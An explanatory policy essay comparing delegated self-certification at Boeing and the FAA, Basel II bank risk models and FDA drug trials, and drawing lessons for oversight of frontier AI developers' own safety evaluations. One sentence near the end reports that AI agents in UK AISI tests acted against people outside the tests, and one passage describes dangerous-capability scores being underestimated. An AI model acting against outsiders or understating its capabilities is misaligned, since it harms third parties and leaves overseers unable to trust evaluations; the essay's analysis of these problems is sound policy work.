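Before an airline can fly passengers in a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer has to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design meets American safety rules. This takes thousands of tests, drawings and calculations, and the FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check them all. It therefore authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to decide on its behalf whether parts of the design comply, a practice called delegated self-certification.

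Around the time of the two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this program, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators in March 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Congress could have provided that money, so delegation was partly a decision about spending.

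The FAA used to appoint these deputies individually. In 2005 it adopted a system that let approved companies choose and manage them. The FAA still decided which parts of a design to delegate, and it delegated more as work on the MAX went on, from about a third of the certification plans at first to almost nine-tenths by late 2016.

### How the FAA approved the 737 MAX

The MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled in some steep maneuvers. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without pilot input.

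In Boeing's original design, MCAS worked only at high speed, and only when two different kinds of sensor showed that the aircraft needed it. It could move the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The new version relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

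Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change, but key certification engineers did not, because Boeing had not sent them a new safety assessment. FAA officials also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals without knowing how much more powerful the software had become.

Boeing's safety case for the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted activation of MCAS, its automated flight-control software, within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and considered the outcome catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

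The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes the two crashes that followed, which killed all 346 people on board. In October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose of a Lion Air flight down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea. Less than five months later, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight.

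The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, blamed Boeing's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which they attributed to regulatory capture. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a February 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, put more emphasis on the FAA's ignorance. It found that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's program did not give the company's deputies enough independence.

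Both accounts could be right, but a lack of skill does not fully explain the FAA's ignorance. If its engineers had known what the new software, MCAS, could do, they could have understood that one faulty sensor might bring down an aircraft. Boeing had a reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training.

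Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The committee replied that the rules were inadequate if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months. An AI developer could also follow every step of its own framework and still release a dangerous model.

The case also shows a risk in proposals to give outside testers less access when a new AI model is only a minor update. The FAA was reviewing changes to an old design, and MCAS looked like a small change. The inspector general found that the FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in existing aircraft. Two of the audit's 14 recommendations are still listed as open, including the one to update that guidance.

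*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends aviation's detailed software records and outside validation as a model for AI. Such records make decisions much easier for an auditor to trace. But the FAA's engineers could not have learned about the new MCAS from Boeing's records unless someone sent them the updated version.

### Taking the authority back

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve each employee whom a large manufacturer chooses as a deputy and forbids managers to interfere with the deputies' work. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates a decision on a critical feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

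Congress kept the delegation system but made the FAA do more of the difficult work itself. The agency approved the MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft, in August 2026, after a review that took almost a decade. FAA (2026) said its staff had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and other novel or critical areas.

The FAA had also taken back a separate task, the final check of each finished aircraft. It ended Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Government inspectors were therefore responsible for certifying new MAX aircraft in 2023, when Boeing delivered one to Alaska Airlines without the bolts meant to hold a panel in place. The panel flew off in midair in January 2024. The government's final check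 did not help because the bolts belonged behind the cabin wall, where inspectors would not normally look at that stage.

Starting in September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks, which let the agency compare the two (FAA 2025). If Boeing had been more lenient, its weeks should have produced fewer reported problems. Funk reports that the two were reaching similar findings. The agency returned full authority over these certificates to Boeing in July 2026 and said that eight months of data had shown consistent production quality (FAA 2026).

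The comparison could not reveal problems that both sets of inspectors missed, and Boeing knew that the FAA was watching. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford argued that his inspectors could now look for defects earlier in production, a change that might have caught the missing bolts. The inspector general has still opened a new audit of the FAA's oversight of manufacturers and suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*.

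A similar comparison would be easier in AI because a developer and a government institute can test identical copies of a model at the same time, whereas Boeing and the FAA inspected different aircraft.

### How banks set their own capital

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. The 1988 Basel I agreement sorted banks' assets into a few broad groups and set a fixed capital requirement for each. Compliance was easy to check, but a safe loan and a risky one in the same group needed the same capital. This gave banks a reason to prefer the risky loan, which paid more interest.

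Bank regulators could not assess the risk of every loan themselves. Under Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, banks could use their own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. Some banks also estimated how much they would lose in a default. Regulators kept control of the formula that converted these estimates into a capital requirement. They also had to approve each model, and the bank first had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years.

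The formula estimates how much the bank would lose in a year so bad that it should occur only once in a thousand years. It then produces a risk weight, and the bank must hold capital equal to 8% of the loan multiplied by that weight. The table shows the result for a €100 million business loan, using Basel II's standard assumptions of a 45% loss after a default and a 2.5-year maturity. The table omits a 6% upward adjustment that Basel II applied to the total.

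| Estimated chance of default in a year | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.3% | €7.39 million |
| 0.5% | 69.6% | €5.57 million |
| 0.1% | 29.7% | €2.37 million |
| 0.05% | 19.7% | €1.57 million |

Suppose the true chance of default is 1% and the bank estimates 0.5%. The bank then needs €1.82 million less capital, a saving of about a quarter, which can support another €33 million of similar loans. Halving the estimate from 0.1% to 0.05% saves about a third. A bank therefore gains proportionally more by underestimating the risk of its safest-looking loans, where defaults are so rare that a supervisor needs a lot of data to notice a mistake.

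### What German banks did with this freedom

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) tested whether banks' estimates were accurate, using the German central bank's records of large business loans from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks used their own models to set capital, but those 45 held about half of the loans.

Supervisors approved the models gradually, so for several years each of the 45 banks had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others with a fixed risk weight. The two groups make a useful comparison because the banks estimated the chance of default for both, but a low estimate reduced the required capital only for the first.

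| Loans at the 45 banks | Capital depended on the bank's estimate | Fixed risk weight for the borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, by year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average risk weight after collateral | 49.0% | 61.6% |
| Average loss rate | 0.51% | 0.49% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks estimated less risk for loans where a low estimate saved them money, yet these loans defaulted at least as often as the others. Because the groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of borrower, Behn and colleagues also looked at firms that borrowed from two of the banks at once. Both banks estimated the same firm's chance of default in the next year, but the estimate was 22% to 29% lower when the bank's capital requirement depended on it. For a typical firm, the lower estimate reduced the capital requirement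 by 12.5% to 17.5%.

The underestimates were largest on loans where banks had the most to gain, such as those to apparently safe firms and those made by banks short of capital. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the model-based loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

The banks charged higher interest on the loans they had reported as safer, so they probably knew more about the risks than their official estimates reflected. But Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. They found that estimates for existing loans did not fall significantly when banks began using them to set capital, and that the largest errors were on new loans. Their explanation resembles Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for its result.

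This evidence weakens the deference claim, that governments should leave rules to the people who know most. The models supervisors had approved predicted which borrowers would default better than the banks' models for loans still awaiting approval, but they still underestimated the risk of default. Dangerous-capability evaluations could also underestimate risk. If a high score means expensive safeguards or a delayed release, staff might choose easier questions or accept a doubtful low score without intending to deceive anyone. Karnofsky described a similar pressure at Anthropic when its policy still required a pause.

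Basel II may also have had benefits. Banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, and Behn and colleagues did not weigh this against the greater risk.

### A limit that needs no knowledge of the model

In 2017, international regulators agreed on an output floor, which limits how much a bank can save by using its own models. The bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard method would give.

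If the €100 million loan were a bank's whole portfolio and its standard risk weight were 100%, the standard requirement would be €8 million and the floor €5.8 million. Lowering the bank's estimate from 1% to 0.5% would still reduce its requirement by €1.59 million, so the bank would keep some incentive to be optimistic. A bank with an estimate of 0.05% would have to hold €5.8 million instead of €1.57 million, even if that estimate were correct.

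The supervisor can enforce this without understanding the bank's model. It works like the limit in the earlier delegation calculation, where an uninformed regulator let the firm choose any rule up to a certain point. In both cases, the regulator accepts that some safe behavior will cost more than it should, to protect against the worst misreporting.

The European Union began phasing in the floor at 50% in 2025. It is 55% in 2026 and should reach 72.5% in 2030, though some temporary concessions for particular loans will last longer.

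The United States is going further. The largest American banks currently calculate their capital requirements using both a standard method and their own models. In March 2026, regulators proposed a single formula for them that largely standardizes the risk weights (Covington, *Banking Agencies Propose Wide-Ranging Capital Reforms*, 2026). It would apply to banks with at least $700 billion in assets, and smaller banks could opt in (Orrick, *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework*, 2026). On December 1, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said she expected to finalize the rules soon (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*).

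Giving banks less discretion does not necessarily make requirements stricter, because regulators can set a standard formula to require as much or as little capital as they like. Federal Reserve (2026) expects the whole package to modestly reduce capital in the banking system.

*Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025) favors simple rules such as a leverage ratio, which sets capital as a share of all assets regardless of risk. But such rules reward banks for choosing riskier assets, as Basel I did. Lawmakers face the same choice with AI. Officials can easily check how much computing power a developer used to train a model, but this is a crude guide to danger. A capability threshold tracks danger more closely but gives the developer more room to influence the result.

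### Drug companies run the trials

To find out whether a drug helps patients, someone has to test it in people and compare them with others who don't take it. In the United States, the manufacturer normally pays for and runs these trials, so it learns the results before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does.

Under a 1938 law, companies had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it if the FDA did not object in time. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency, thought the evidence was weak and kept asking for more. The drug was still not on sale in the United States in late 1961, when doctors in Europe and Australia linked it to severe birth defects.

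Neither Kelsey nor the company knew that thalidomide caused birth defects. She could stop the sale because the company had to convince her and had not. But the law did little to control how drugs were used before approval. The company had already given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on their patients, and some of those patients had children with birth defects.

Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, using "adequate and well-controlled investigations". They could no longer sell a drug just because the FDA had not objected. The FDA also gained more control over human trials.

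Today a company must send the FDA its plan before first testing a drug on people, and the agency has 30 days to stop the trial. They often discuss the design of the larger trials, including what result would count as success. The company later submits detailed data on individual patients, which FDA statisticians can use to repeat the analysis, and inspectors can visit the trial sites. The agency then approves the drug, rejects it or asks for more evidence.

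Congress could require well-controlled trials without knowing how to design one for each disease. This is evidence against the necessity claim, since legislators wrote a workable rule and left the technical details for later. But in *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter showed that during the 1950s FDA staff were already developing the idea of judging whether drugs worked. Some of the expertise therefore came before the 1962 law, which modestly supports the expertise explanation.

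The FDA also relied on outside experts. The 1962 law applied to drugs already on sale, and the agency did not have enough staff to review them all. In 1966 it turned to the National Academy of Sciences, which set up panels of outside experts to advise on the evidence. The government decided what to do about the panels' findings. By 1984, the FDA had found about 1,050 of more than 3,400 products ineffective.

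### Paying for the reviewers

By the late 1980s, the FDA's careful review of a new drug took more than two years on average, and patients with AIDS protested that they could not wait. The economist Sam Peltzman had argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them. Other researchers replied that the decline had begun before the law and also affected countries without one like it.

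The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 made companies pay for faster reviews. In return, the FDA agreed to deadlines, eventually aiming to decide most standard applications within 12 months and urgent ones within six. Congress had to maintain its funding of the agency so that the fees added to that money instead of replacing it. The FDA hired hundreds of reviewers, and decisions became much faster.

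In fiscal 2025, a company paid about $4.3 million to submit a new drug application with clinical data. If AI developers paid that much for each of 20 frontier models a year, the fees would raise $86 million, slightly more than the Institute for Progress thinks CAISI needs. Congress could use the fees to pay for testers without taking money from other programs. Each fee would be small compared with what a leading developer spends on a model.

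Companies now provide well over half of the money for drug reviews through user fees, and the FDA negotiates its review deadlines with them every five years. In 2008, Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs the agency approved just before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than other drugs. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, deadline pressure may have led reviewers to approve some drugs they would otherwise have questioned for longer.

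Even a careful review can miss a harm. If 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 reactions among a million patients. Common harms can also be hard to see. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Many older patients have heart attacks anyway, so doctors were unlikely to notice the increase without a comparison group. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA more power to demand studies and new warnings after approval.

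### Who can check the firm's answer

The FAA, bank supervisors and the FDA depend on firms for information, but each can eventually compare what a firm reported with what happened.

| Industry | What the firm reports | What later shows whether it was right | Who can overrule the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | A design meets the safety rules | Crashes, failures and near misses | The FAA |
| Banks | How likely a borrower is to default | Defaults, usually within a few years | Bank supervisors |
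| Drugs | Benefits and side effects in a trial | Further trials and patients' health after approval | The FDA |
| Frontier AI | Whether a model is dangerous and its safeguards are adequate | Break-ins and other incidents, but no catastrophe so far | The European Commission for the EU market; in the US, mainly officials using export controls |

The FAA could take back Boeing's authority to issue certificates because the agency had granted it. American AI developers began judging their own models without a grant, so there was nothing to withdraw. An agency that withdraws a delegation also needs another way to get the work done. FAA inspectors could issue certificates themselves, and banks can switch to a standard formula, but no AI regulator has a standard test to use if it stops trusting a developer's own tests.

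The main weakness of the comparison is that AI lacks agreed tests. Banks may disagree about how likely a borrower is to default, but regulators have defined what counts as a default. A drug company and the FDA can agree before a trial begins that success means, for example, fewer deaths within five years. AI developers use different thresholds and baselines from one another, and a low score may mean only that the testers failed to bring out what the model can do.

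There are also far fewer outcomes against which to check AI developers' risk estimates. Behn and colleagues could expose the banks' optimism because thousands of borrowers had defaulted. Nobody can check an estimated 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI catastrophe this way. Regulators could instead ask developers to predict smaller events, such as how many hours outside testers will need to defeat a safeguard, and compare the predictions with the results. If a developer's predictions were consistently too optimistic, its estimates of catastrophic risk would deserve less trust, though accurate predictions of small events would not prove those estimates right.

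Regulators could also look for an equivalent of the banks' interest rates, which were a better guide to risk than the official estimates. If a company told a regulator that a model was safe but barred its own staff from using it for sensitive work, the restriction might be better evidence of the model's risk than the company's report.

### Could an agency approve AI models like drugs?

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell call the FDA's method approval regulation, in which a company must run certain experiments and then get a government license based at least partly on the results. They conclude that the method would fit frontier AI poorly if governments simply copied it.

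One difficulty with licensing AI models is defining the product. A drug is a particular chemical at a particular dose, but a developer or customer can train an AI model further, connect it to new tools or build it into another product, and each change may affect what the model can do. Several companies may be involved, so it is not obvious which of them should need the license.

Carpenter and Ezell also point out that people don't know enough about some AI harms to put probabilities on them. A drug trial can estimate how often patients have a reaction, but it is much harder to design an experiment to estimate how often a model would help cause a pandemic. The harm may also spread beyond the people who use the product. A drug trial mainly endangers its participants, who have agreed to take part, whereas the agents in UK AISI's tests in July 2026 acted against people outside the tests.

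Carpenter and Ezell think governments can overcome some of these problems by learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favorable to approval regulation, but it too lists work that governments should do before applying such regulation to frontier models.

The hardest decision would be who has to prove what. When Anthropic could not show in 2025 whether its latest model's risk was low or high, it strengthened its safeguards and continued. A drug company in that position would normally have to keep its product off the market and gather more evidence.

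If developers had to prove safety, officials could stop a release without fully understanding the danger, as Kelsey could at the FDA. But given the doubts of UK AISI's directors about current safety techniques, the rule could amount to a ban on much more capable systems until the science improved. Some people would welcome that, while others would object that delay also harms people, as patients with AIDS said of the FDA.

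Governments could adopt a smaller part of drug regulation much sooner. American law requires companies to register most drug trials in a public database, which makes it harder to hide a trial that went badly. A similar rule could require AI developers to file their planned evaluations and pass marks with a regulator before testing a model. The regulator could then notice if a developer had dropped a test or changed a pass mark after seeing the score, even without knowing which tests were best.
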